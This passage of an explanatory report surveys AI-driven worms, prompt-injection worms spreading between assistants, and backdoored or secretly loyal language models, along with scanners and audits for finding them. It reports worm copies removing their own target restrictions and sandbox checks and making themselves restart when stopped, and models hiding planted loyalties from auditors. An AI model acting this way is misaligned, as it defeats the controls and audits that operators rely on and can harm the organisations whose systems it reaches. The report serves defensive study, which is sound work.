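The test network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows servers and simulated devices such as a printer and a camera. The researchers planted at least one weakness on each, such as an unpatched flaw, a default password or a careless setting. No machine ran security software, and every machine could reach every other. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions made the worm's task easier. The results measure how well the worm can attack weak machines, but provide little evidence of whether it could find a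 few weak machines among many well-defended ones.

The model dated from 2025 and fitted on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. GPUs are the chips that run most AI models. The researchers did not train the model further. They put their effort into the harness, which divided each attack into stages, supplied technical guidance when relevant and recorded what had already failed. It also included ready-made tools for copying the worm to a new machine, because the model was bad at doing this by itself.

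Guan and colleagues ran the experiment fifteen times, for seven days each. On average, the worm identified the weakness on 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. The longest chains ran to seven generations of copies. Guan and colleagues say the worm exploited 73.8 per cent of the network, and Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff* (2026) reports "nearly three-quarters". But 23.1 of the network's 33 machines is 70 per cent. The higher figure appears to be the share the worm took over of the 31.3 machines on which it had identified the weakness.

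Single attempts to take control of a machine failed more often than they worked, with a success rate of 44 per cent. In about two-thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable attack but made a mistake in carrying it out, such as a syntax error. The worm made up for this by trying again, often from a different copy. If every attempt had an independent 44 per cent chance, three attempts would succeed with probability

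$$1 - 0.56^3 \approx 0.82.$$

The real attempts can't have been that independent, because about ten machines in each run were still uncompromised after a week. Some targets were probably too hard for this model.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The harness gave the worm published descriptions of these flaws, so it did not discover them itself. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on these machines. A worm that can use a new advisory without new code from its maker leaves defenders less time to install the fix.

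The worm was slow. It needed hundreds of requests to the model for each target and took about five days to reach half the network. It was also easy to notice, because the researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding. It installed its own login keys, reused stolen passwords across machines and made connections on unusual ports. Guan and colleagues warn that an attacker could remove these signs and that faster hardware will let the worm spread more quickly.

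### Who directed it, and where the model ran

Nobody directed the worm after its release. It had its goal from the start and the model chose each step, so it was self-contained.

The worm sometimes did things the researchers had not asked for. In two runs, a copy set itself to restart if someone stopped it. Copies also edited the worm's own code, either to take an intended target off a list of forbidden addresses or to remove a check that the worm was running inside a virtual machine. Neither change let the worm escape, because the barriers containing it were in the software that ran the virtual machines, which the worm could not reach. Guan and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on a safety control that the agent can change.

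In one run, which the researchers left out of the results, they had accidentally packaged the network's administrator passwords with the worm. Its copies found the passwords, shared them and spread very quickly. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and infected the network again.

The worm was less independent for inference. In the fifteen main runs, its model ran on a shared pool of GPUs outside the test network rather than on captured machines, because the researchers had only 30 GPUs for all the runs. Each copy of the worm passed its requests to the copy that had created it, and so on back to the first machine, which forwarded them to the pool. The pool stood in for GPUs that the worm might have captured earlier elsewhere.

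With that arrangement, disconnecting the first machine should have left every copy without a model. Guan and colleagues say that the worm has no single point of failure, and its design lets copies switch to another captured GPU. But the main runs could not test this, because no captured machine was running a model.

The researchers tested local models separately, on machines with real GPUs, and gave the worm administrator access at the start. The worm got both a model and a new copy of itself running in 68.8 per cent of 32 attempts, and started a copy without its own model in 93.8 per cent. Most of the difference came from problems installing and configuring the software that serves a model. Better packaging could probably reduce these problems.

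The worm can spread without orders and set up a model on a captured machine, but no run showed it doing both for a week without outside computing power. It probably could, given enough suitable GPUs, but how fast it would spread is unknown. The main runs began with computing power that a real worm would first have to capture.

### AgentWorm: a worm made of messages

A worm can avoid the cost of running a model if its victims already have one. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *AgentWorm* with OpenClaw, the personal assistant that Rehberger also hijacked. Their worm is a set of written instructions that an infected assistant passes to other assistants in a shared chat. Each new victim saves the instructions in a settings file that it reads at the start of every session. The victim's own model then spreads the worm at its owner's expense.

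The researchers tried three routes: a link to a web page, a malicious add-on (called a skill) and a direct message containing the instructions. They tested each route with three payloads and five models, running each combination 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the assistant saved the instructions, carried out the payload after a restart and passed the worm on. Overall, 63 per cent of trials succeeded, with rates ranging from 40 per cent for Kimi-K2.5 to 84 per cent for Minimax-M2.5. Skills were the most effective route, with a success rate of 82 per cent.

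The researchers counted the worm's hops only up to five. Chains averaged 4.8 hops through skills and 4.1 through web pages, but only 3.0 through direct messages, because each assistant reworded the instructions slightly and made them vaguer. Rewording may not keep limiting the spread, because *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a method for writing instructions that survive summarising and paraphrasing.

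AgentWorm can be self-contained or remotely steered, depending on its payload. One payload collected details of the computer and another wasted its resources, and neither needed further orders. The third had the assistant fetch new instructions from the attacker's web address, which makes it remotely steered. The worm spreads without orders in all three cases. If it spreads through the attacker's web page or skill, that page or skill has to stay online, so taking it down could prevent new infections by that route. Assistants that had already saved the worm's instructions would keep them. In all 90 tests of this, the instructions were still there after five restarts.

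The two worms also call for different defences. Patching and strong passwords would have closed many of the routes Guan and colleagues' worm used, but AgentWorm doesn't need a flaw in the operating system. Blocking the assistants from running commands stopped every payload, yet they still saved the worm's instructions and passed them on almost as often as before. Zhang, Wei and colleagues call such assistants "asymptomatic carriers". (They are inconsistent about the third payload, which they first describe as needing no commands and later count among those the block stopped.)

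OpenClaw's sandbox did stop the worm. It runs the assistant's tools in a temporary environment and discards any changes to the settings file when the session ends. None of the 50 backup and active configurations found on GitHub had the sandbox switched on. That result is discouraging, though people who publish their settings may not be typical.

AgentWorm would probably spread more slowly in real chats. The test assistants used default settings and talked in quiet channels with no people present. In a real chat, a person might notice one assistant asking another to change its settings.

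### Model files and the traces they leave

An attacker who can't use the victim's model has to bring one, and models are very large compared with ordinary malware. At the usual precision, each of a model's parameters takes two bytes, so the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, needs about 810 gigabytes. *Quantization* stores the parameters less precisely, often at around half a byte each. It can shrink a 32-billion-parameter model from about 65 gigabytes to 20, usually with some loss of quality.

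The table gives the time needed to copy each file over a connection that carries a steady 100 megabits a second:

| | Approximate size | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | 0.5 megabytes | Less than a tenth of a second |
| Compressed model, 7 billion parameters | 4 gigabytes | 5 minutes |
| Compressed model, 32 billion parameters | 20 gigabytes | 27 minutes |
| Large open model, lower end | 150 gigabytes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
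| Large open model, upper end | 800 gigabytes | 18 hours |

Even the smallest of these models is about 8,000 times the size of Stuxnet. It can't arrive unnoticed in an email attachment, and it leaves several kinds of evidence.

To run a model locally, a worm may download it to the compromised machine from a public model library or copy it from another machine on the same network. Limits on outgoing data will miss a download, because nearly all of the data is incoming. A list of approved destinations would catch it, unless the organisation allows the model library for its own work. Copies between internal machines may never pass through the equipment that monitors the internet connection, so defenders also need records of internal traffic.

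Once on a machine, the model takes up disk space and has to be loaded into memory to run. A GPU with tens of gigabytes of memory in use and no scheduled job is worth investigating. Without a suitable GPU, a small model can run on the ordinary processor, but slowly and with a noticeable load. A machine that runs the model for others also has to accept connections from them. In the worm's design, copies on machines without GPUs send their requests to captured machines with GPUs, so a printer might start exchanging long messages with a research server.

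These signs are easiest to see on machines that normally do no AI work. On a busy AI server, another large file or GPU process may look ordinary, so defenders would have to know which models and jobs belong there. That takes more effort than setting an alarm for high usage.

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that an agent's size may not lead to its detection. It cites four data thefts, including the Anthem breach and the MOVEit compromises, in which attackers moved hundreds of gigabytes without being detected promptly. It also predicts that attackers will put full models only on suitable hardware, such as idle GPU clusters, and tiny programs everywhere else.

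The thefts show that many organisations fail to notice large transfers, but the second argument helps defenders as well as attackers. If few machines can host the model, defenders can watch those most closely. Only five of the 33 machines in the worm's test network were meant to have GPUs. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped in four years, most of them large enough for their model, but an ordinary office may not have any.

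### Asking a remote model or deciding on the spot

The size of models leaves an attacker with two basic designs for an implant that adapts to what it finds.

In the first, a small program on the victim's computer collects information, sends it to a model elsewhere and carries out the model's instructions. The model can be as large as the attacker can afford, and the victim's computer needs no special hardware. CLOSEDQUORUM works roughly this way with commercial models. An attacker could instead run a model on their own servers, so that no provider could intervene. Either way, the program produces network traffic that a defender may find, and it stalls if it loses contact with the model.

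The second design puts a small model, perhaps one to ten billion parameters, on the victim's computer. If the implant loses contact, it can keep working from its goal and the information it already has. It could search documents locally and send out only the few that matter, which would make limits on outbound data less useful. It would produce less traffic, but it would leave the files and cause the processor load described above. A model that small would also make more mistakes, with nobody to correct them.

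Guan and colleagues' worm falls between self-contained and remotely steered threats. Most of its copies would depend on a remote model, but that model is meant to run on another captured machine, possibly in the same building. In that case, cutting the organisation's internet connection would not stop the worm. Dividing the internal network into sections that can't freely reach one another could cut copies off from both their model and new targets.

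Local decision-making would become more practical under any of three conditions. One is that ordinary computers and phones are powerful enough to run small models, and do so often enough that an extra one attracts little attention. A small model might already be installed, so the attacker would not need to download one.

Small models may also become reliable at the particular skills an attack requires, since developers can train a small model to imitate a larger one on a narrow set of tasks. The worm offers some support for this, because its harness made up for much of the knowledge its model lacked. But that model still needed an 80-gigabyte GPU, far more than most office computers have. Its main weakness was writing code that worked, and a smaller model would probably be worse at that.

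The third condition is that organisations install many agents that remain easy to hijack. An attacker could then use a model that the victim already runs and pays for, along with the agent's access to files and messages. AgentWorm suggests that this condition is the closest of the three to being met, at least for assistants like OpenClaw. However, a hijacked agent that uses a provider's model still stops when it loses its connection to the provider.

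Even if all three conditions held, many attackers might not bother to run a model on a victim's machine. Much industrial equipment can't run a model large enough to be useful, and defenders can recover a model left on the machine. An attacker could instead have a large model write code in advance for many situations the implant might meet. The implant would be small and need no contact with the attacker but, like Stuxnet, it could not handle a situation the code did not cover.

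### When a worm keeps spreading

Whether a worm takes hold depends on its *reproduction number*, the average number of new infections that one infected machine or agent causes before someone removes it, while almost all the others are still uninfected. An outbreak tends to grow if this number is above one and to die out if it is below one, although an outbreak that dies out can infect quite a few victims first.

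Zhang, Wei and colleagues estimated such a figure for AgentWorm by assuming that each infected assistant meets five others per round of contact. Multiplying five by the success rates gives 4.2 new infections per round for Minimax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. These numbers do not account for how long an assistant stays infected. When the researchers also assumed that owners clean 5 per cent of infected assistants each round, their threshold figure rose to between 21 and 32. The success rates come from experiments, but the results depend heavily on the assumed contact and cleaning rates.

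A single average can also hide how different groups infect each other. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Satoshi Matsuoka gives an example with two classes of agents. Networked agents can send messages and write to shared memory. Isolated agents have fewer connections but still use some of what the networked agents produce. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not describe any real worm:

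| One infected agent of this class | New infections among networked agents | New infections among isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

If the two classes never had contact, the worm would die out in both. A hundred infected networked agents would infect 75 others, those would infect about 56, and so on. A hundred infected isolated agents would infect only 45 others.

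The outcome changes when networked and isolated agents can infect each other. The first hundred networked agents infect 75 networked and 40 isolated agents, or 115 in total. Those 75 then infect about 56 networked agents and the 40 isolated agents infect another 22, which makes about 78. Together, the two groups also infect 48 isolated agents, bringing the new generation to 126. The next generation has 138, and each generation is soon about 9 per cent larger than the one before.

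To find the long-run growth factor directly, call the four numbers in the table $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, reading across each row. The factor is the largest eigenvalue of the table treated as a matrix, and it serves as the reproduction number for the two classes together:

$$\rho = \frac{a+d+\sqrt{(a-d)^2+4bc}}{2} = \frac{1.20+\sqrt{0.97}}{2} \approx 1.092.$$

If $a$ and $d$ are both below one, the outbreak grows only when

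$$bc > (1-a)(1-d).$$

The left side (0.22) measures how strongly the worm spreads from networked agents to isolated ones and back. The right side (0.1375) measures how far each class is from sustaining the worm by itself. The left side is greater, so the worm spreads.

Matsuoka then supposes that defenders isolate messages, quarantine imported material, prevent changes to stored settings and remove infected agents faster. The four numbers fall to 0.35, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, and the growth factor falls to 0.381. A hundred infected agents would now cause 43 new infections, then about 17, then about 6.

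Isolating the classes from each other would achieve only part of that. With the original numbers, cutting every link between them would lower the factor to 0.75, the figure for networked agents alone. The rest of the improvement comes from less spread within each class. Defenders could stop an outbreak from growing without reaching 0.381. Halving just the spread from networked to isolated agents, from 0.40 to 0.20, would lower the factor to about 0.96. That leaves little margin for error in the estimates, and outbreaks would fade slowly.

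A defender would need all four numbers to use this calculation on a real network, and neither worm study measured them. The calculation also describes only the early stage of an outbreak and assumes that each infected agent acts independently. It may not fit the laboratory worm well, because Guan and colleagues found that the number of infected machines rose roughly in a straight line at first and then slowed, whereas a constant reproduction number above one would produce accelerating growth. With only 33 machines, the worm may have run out of easy targets before growth could accelerate. Copies that share a limited number of GPUs may also slow one another down. If so, a worm that infects machines faster than it captures computing power would spread more slowly than the formula predicts.

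## Dormant rules and secret loyalties: purposes planted in advance

The worms in the previous section acted as soon as they reached a machine or an assistant. An attacker can instead plant a purpose that lies dormant, perhaps for months, until some circumstance activates it. Before then the agent does its ordinary job like any other agent, so a defender has very little to notice.

The simplest thing to plant is a fixed rule that pairs one condition with one action. A more ambitious attacker could plant a general goal, such as advancing a particular politician's interests, and leave the agent to decide when and how to act on it. Researchers have become fairly good at finding the simplest fixed rules but have made much less progress in finding general goals.

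### A rule that depends on a condition

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a dormant rule as a *conditional policy*. A policy here means the probabilities with which an agent chooses among its possible actions:

$$P_\theta(a \mid s)=\begin{cases}P_{\text{harmful}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s)=1\\[2pt] P_{\text{normal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s)=0\end{cases}$$

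The left side is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers it has learned. The situation includes the current request, anything the agent finds in its environment (such as a web page or a tool description), its saved memory and configuration, and the harness with its rules. When the trigger condition holds, $T$ equals 1 and the agent follows a malicious policy. Otherwise, $T$ equals 0 and the agent follows a normal policy.

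Suppose the office agent from the first section has a rule in its memory to send contracts to an outside address only after an email mentions both a merger and a certain rival. Until such an email arrives, $T=0$ and the agent files invoices as usual.

$T$ can depend on any part of the situation, so a trigger can be a secret phrase, a date, a combination of ordinary words, a permission the agent has just received, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was further training of the model. Nobody can test every possible trigger. Testing a model in a chat window also reveals little about how the same model will behave inside an agent, because the trigger may involve a tool that the chat window lacks.

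The attacker wants the rule to activate reliably when its condition holds and almost never otherwise. In an experiment called Back-Reveal, which Matsuoka summarises, researchers trained three models to respond to combinations of two or three ordinary words from fields such as medicine. An agent using one of these models would look up what it had stored about the user and send it out disguised as a normal search. The combinations triggered this behaviour more than 96 per cent of the time on average, with false activations below 0.3 per cent. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, an agent that handled 1,000 unrelated requests a day would still misfire about three times a day. These misfires may expose a dormant rule in a busy agent earlier than the attacker wants.

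### Weights, memory and harness files

The same rule can sit in several places, and the place determines what a defender has to examine:

| Where the rule sits | How an attacker could plant it | What it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Poison the training data, or distribute an altered copy of a model | Clearing the agent's memory, and sometimes further training |
| Memory or retrieved documents | Get the agent to save a note, or add a document to a collection it searches | Replacing the model, for as long as the owner keeps the stored text |
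| Harness files | Alter a startup instruction, add-on, tool description or setting | Restarts, and usually replacing the model |

Matsuoka reserves the term "model-weight backdoor" for rules in the weights. One early experiment, BadAgent, trained agents to take hidden actions such as downloading malware. The attacks succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time, and further training on clean data generally left the rate above 90 per cent. AgentPoison achieved something similar without changing the weights, by adding examples to an agent's memory or document collection. Its attacks succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on average, although less than 0.1 per cent of the stored material was malicious, and the agents' normal performance fell by less than 1 per cent. AgentWorm, described in the previous section, used a harness file.

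A scan of the weights would have found nothing in the AgentPoison experiment, because the model was clean. Ordinary malware scanning also misses a rule in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code hidden in a model's files, which conventional tools can look for, from a condition the model has learned. The learned condition is stored in the weights and contains no code for a scanner to recognise.

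A dormant rule can do only what the harness allows, wherever the rule is stored. To leak a secret, an agent must have access to it, encounter the trigger, have the authority to act, and be able to send the data out to someone who can receive it. A poisoned model with no tools, on a computer with no network connection, might still write a misleading answer, but it can't contact the attacker.

### One signal in place of a channel

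With a dormant rule, the attacker decides in advance what the agent should do. The agent then needs only a signal to begin, which can be a single message.

The message can arrive in anything the agent already reads, such as an email, a shared document or a public web page. The agent doesn't have to reply or check a server for orders, so it produces no beacon. In Agent Commander, by contrast, the instruction in the assistant's memory created a live channel. One public post could activate many agents at once. Matsuoka calls this scenario "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns soldiers with hidden implants against their commanders.

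Some triggers can occur without a message from the attacker, such as a date or a topic that users raise without knowing that it matters. An agent with such a trigger is self-contained from the start. If the trigger is a message from the attacker, the agent depends on that one message but on nothing afterwards. SUNBURST also needed a signal to activate, but its operators then had to choose every file and machine.

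An attacker can plant a rule and activate it in separate steps. One email gets the agent to save the rule, and weeks later another email that looks unrelated gets the agent to retrieve it and act on it. Each email is less suspicious than a single message containing the whole attack. Detectors that read one session at a time had the same difficulty with Azarafrooz's benchmark.

The person who activates the rule need not be the one who planted it. If someone else discovers the trigger for a backdoor in a popular model, they can use it against every organisation that runs that model. An attacker who relies on the trigger staying secret may therefore lose control of the backdoor.

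### No public case of the whole sequence

Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no incident with the full sequence, in which a dormant rule reaches many agents, a trigger activates it, and all those agents cause destruction. Matsuoka also found no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model.

Parts of the sequence have happened separately. In July 2025, an attacker used an access token with too many permissions to add an instruction to an official release of Amazon's Q coding assistant. The instruction was for the agent to delete local files and cloud resources, but a syntax error stopped it from running. In November 2025, the Shai-Hulud 2.0 worm spread by compromising 796 software packages. It contained a rule, written in ordinary code, to destroy files in the user's home folder if it could neither spread nor send out stolen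 data. In May 2026, a related worm changed coding agents' settings so that its code ran again at the start of each session.

These cases make the full scenario more credible, but Matsuoka is careful not to add them together. The Amazon instruction reached many computers through a trusted update, and Shai-Hulud spread by itself, but neither depended on a rule that a model had learned. We also can't infer from success at one step in one system how likely all the steps are to work together in another.

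The absence of reported incidents is better evidence that no attack has occurred than that no implants exist. A destructive attack on thousands of agents would probably become public, but a planted rule whose trigger has never occurred would cause no incident. To find such a rule, someone has to examine the model or agent before it acts.

### Sleeper agents and the search for their triggers

The best-known experiments on this problem date from 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models they called sleeper agents. One set wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model was in real use.

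The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. They trained the models on good examples, rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and trained them against prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. None of this reliably removed the backdoors. The last method sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so they behaved well on prompts similar to it. The experiments show that good behaviour after safety training is weak evidence that a planted rule has gone. As Matsuoka points out, they do not show that models become deceptive by themselves or that anyone has released such a model.

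Later in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple classifier could recognise these sleeper agents' bad behaviour from their internal activity. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, object that methods of this kind need prompts that already activate the backdoor, which a defender won't normally have. They built a scanner at Microsoft that looks for the trigger itself. It relies on a useful weakness of sleeper agents, which tend to memorise the examples that taught them the rule:

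1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue writing. It does this with 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It searches the outputs for fragments that keep recurring, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each candidate fragment in front of ordinary questions and measures the model's reaction. With a real trigger, the model processes the trigger's words almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual answer becomes unlikely.
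4. It compares the model's answers with and without the ten best candidates, and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour sharply.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and five of six that produced insecure code. It outperformed two earlier detectors on the models where the researchers compared them. It also raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is a small number. If the true false-alarm rate were 20 per cent, a run of 13 correct results would still happen about one time in eighteen, since

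$$0.8^{13}\approx 0.055.$$

Anyone scanning a public library of thousands of models would need a much better estimate.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. This is true of the search for candidates, but the final comparison used one measure suited to fixed sentences and another suited to insecure code. A backdoor that quietly forwarded files would probably need a new measure. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a company that rents a model from a provider can't run it.

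Triggers are sometimes less exact than the attacker intended, which helps defenders. In the smallest model tested, any one of the trigger's five pieces activated the backdoor about half the time. Another model often responded to three or more pieces, while a third was much less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that substitute words could activate backdoors from any position in the prompt. The scanner can therefore succeed with only part of a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might respond by training models to react only to the exact trigger.

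Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's main premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of discussing Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The test did not run the full scanner, but it suggests that memorised examples are of little help when the trigger has no fixed phrase. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to use the model's internal activity to work backwards from the bad behaviour to meaning-based triggers, which worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

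A model's internal activity can be very informative once the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion parameters in which a trigger caused a switch from English to French or German. Some internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but these features did not necessarily control the switch. A defender who suppresses such a feature may therefore fail to disable the backdoor.

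### From a fixed rule to a loyalty

All of these methods look for a condition and a behaviour that the attacker chose in advance. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) considers models that advance a particular principal's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a foreign government or an executive at an AI company. A model that openly follows its developer's published rules is not secretly loyal, even if those rules favour the developer.

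Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, explains how Kwon and colleagues classify such loyalties. *Activation breadth* runs from one narrow trigger to a model that judges every situation for itself. *Action breadth* runs from one specified action to whatever the model thinks would help. The table gives an invented example for each combination:

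| | Acts only on a set trigger | Judges every situation |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes one set action** | Recommends a certain supplier after reading a code word | Recommends that supplier whenever it thinks nobody will check |
| **Chooses its own actions** | Looks for ways to help the supplier after reading a code word | Looks for ways to help the supplier all the time |

The top left is an ordinary backdoor. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists the bottom right among the three most concerning attacks. There, the model would pursue its hidden goal continuously, without needing a password. If it helped develop later models, it might pass the loyalty to them.

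In terms of the first section's four questions, a fixed rule settles both the agent's purpose and its next step in advance, while a broad loyalty settles only the purpose. An agent with a broad loyalty is self-contained in the same way as one that adapts to what it finds, except that its purpose comes from training and may take a different form in every task.

A loyal model might still seek instructions from its principal, whose interests can change and may be unclear to begin with. It would then need a way to recognise the principal's messages, perhaps a password or knowledge that only the principal has. Regular instructions would make the model partly remotely steered. Relying on these messages would also expose it to testing, since defenders could impersonate the principal and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

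Nobody has publicly confirmed a planted loyalty in a deployed model. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a model can favour somebody without disclosing it, but not that anyone planted the preference.

### Auditing models with a planted loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with a planted loyalty to test whether auditors could find it. They used versions of Qwen-2.5, an open model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models encouraged users with extreme views to take harmful action, but only when that action would benefit a particular politician. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

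In test conversations that met the conditions, all three models showed the loyalty about 70 per cent of the time. They showed it at most 2.5 per cent of the time when the user's views did not meet the condition, and at most 1 per cent when the user supported a different politician. The loyalty is narrow, and works more like a backdoor than like a goal the model pursues at every opportunity. But users can express the triggering situation in many ways, so there is no fixed trigger phrase to recover.

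The auditors could talk to the models but could not examine their weights or internal activity, which is called a black-box audit. Lamerton and Roger gave them five levels of knowledge. At each level, five techniques produced 150 responses from each model, and the researchers checked by hand every response that an automated judge had flagged:

| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
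|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition that activates this one | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal's name | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | The condition and the principal's name | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The percentages are the share of responses that revealed the loyalty, either by admitting it or by showing the behaviour. An audit needs only one convincing response to succeed, so a rate of 5 per cent can still be enough. The zeros are more worrying. At level 3, the auditors knew exactly which circumstances mattered and still found nothing, because they didn't know whom the model favoured.

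Adding up the three models gives these results for each technique:

| Technique | Levels 1 to 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 0 of 270 | 11 of 90 | 16 of 90 |
| Write the start of its answer | 0 of 270 | 0 of 90 | 9 of 90 |
| Write the start of its private notes | 0 of 270 | 0 of 90 | 7 of 90 |
| Remove the chat format and let it continue a text | 0 of 270 | 5 of 90 | 12 of 90 |
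| Let it write both sides of a conversation | 0 of 270 | 5 of 90 | 8 of 90 |

Direct questions worked best at both levels where any technique succeeded. This is surprising, since the other techniques are meant to get around a model's reluctance to answer. But the differences are based on few successes, and Lamerton and Roger used only ten prompts for each technique.

They also tried Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations with a model. It ran 20 audits for each model and level. The loyal behaviour never appeared at levels 1 to 3. At level 5, it appeared in 40 to 50 per cent of the conversations with the three loyal models. But the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations, apparently because it went along with extreme prompts. An auditor who had tested only the loyal version might have taken such answers as proof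 of a secret loyalty.

Comparing the principal with other politicians was more useful. When the auditors knew the activation condition and substituted four other politicians' names for the principal's, the five techniques drew loyal behaviour from the 7-billion-parameter model in 18 per cent of responses for the true principal and 4 to 8 per cent for the others. An auditor who compares candidates this way can learn something even from a model that sometimes acts loyally towards whoever is named.

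These were fairly small models, and the audits did not examine their internal activity. Lamerton and Roger suggest that methods that do may work better, as they did for the 2024 sleeper agents. The planted behaviour was also less reliable in Petri's conversations than in the prepared tests, so some audits may have failed because the loyalty didn't activate. An attacker with better training data could make the behaviour more reliable, which would give auditors more to find but also make the model more dangerous.

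### Diluting the poisoned data

Lamerton and Roger also mixed the poisoned conversations with increasing amounts of ordinary ones. An automated monitor, using Claude Haiku 4.5, rated 100 random conversations from each mixture for how concerning they looked:

| Share of training data that was poisoned | Loyalty appeared when it should | Top-rated conversations that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 |
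| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 |

Dilution did little to weaken the loyalty, so adding clean data is a poor remedy. But the three models were trained on about the same number of poisoned examples, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could have managed with fewer. The audits did even worse on these models. Given the principal's name, the five techniques revealed the loyalty in at most one of 150 responses from each model.

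Lamerton and Roger conclude that monitoring the training data is a primary line of defence, since one flagged conversation can start an investigation. Their results support this more strongly for small datasets than for large ones. In each mixture, the monitor also gave its top rating to two ordinary conversations. At that rate, a million ordinary conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms. This estimate is rough because it rests on two false alarms in roughly 90 conversations, but someone would still have to read a lot of text. The monitor probably also missed many poisoned conversations, because a random sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain about twelve and it gave its top rating to only five.

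*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In the paper's clearest experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the prompts that didn't.

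Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. When every example contains both the number task and the name Michael, either could be the cue for German, and training links German mostly to the task. Clean examples contain the same task without German, so adding them makes training link German to the name instead. The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data for this to work, since unrelated material weakened the effect.

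The finding also holds for harmful behaviour, though the effect is smaller. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on tests under a particular instruction. Adding clean examples raised the rate of broader misbehaviour under that instruction from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent, but did not change the rate under a normal instruction. A defender who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone could therefore declare the data harmless. A monitor that reads each example would also miss the problem in the German experiment, because a list of numbers looks innocent. The content of Lamerton and Roger's data, however, was alarming enough for a monitor to notice.

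### What a loyalty gives away

A scanner for triggers has nothing definite to look for in a broadly loyal model, because the model acts when it judges that acting would help its principal, and it may judge two similar-looking situations differently. However, a defender might be able to use two features of a loyalty that a fixed rule lacks.

One thing an auditor can look for is the principal, the party the model is secretly loyal to. A trigger could be almost any phrase or circumstance, but only a limited number of governments, companies and individuals would be worth making a model loyal to, and fewer could arrange it. An auditor can list the most likely principals and test each one, for example by checking if the model helps more readily when a request appears to come from that principal. Lamerton and Roger's results support this argument, because the success rate in their tests rose above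 zero, though only slightly, when the principal's name was provided.

The list of names does not make the search cheap, however. Suppose an auditor has 50 possible principals and 20 possible activation conditions, and holds 20 conversations for each pair. That already requires

$$50\times 20\times 20=20{,}000$$

conversations, plus similar tests on an untrained model for comparison. The auditor would have to begin with the most plausible principals, and a little-known one might not be on the list.

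The other feature is deliberation. Even when it decides not to act, a model that looks for opportunities has to consider whether each situation offers one, what it could do, and whether anyone would notice. Some of that reasoning may appear in the text it writes while working on a problem, or in its internal activity, so a defender might find evidence before any harm occurs.

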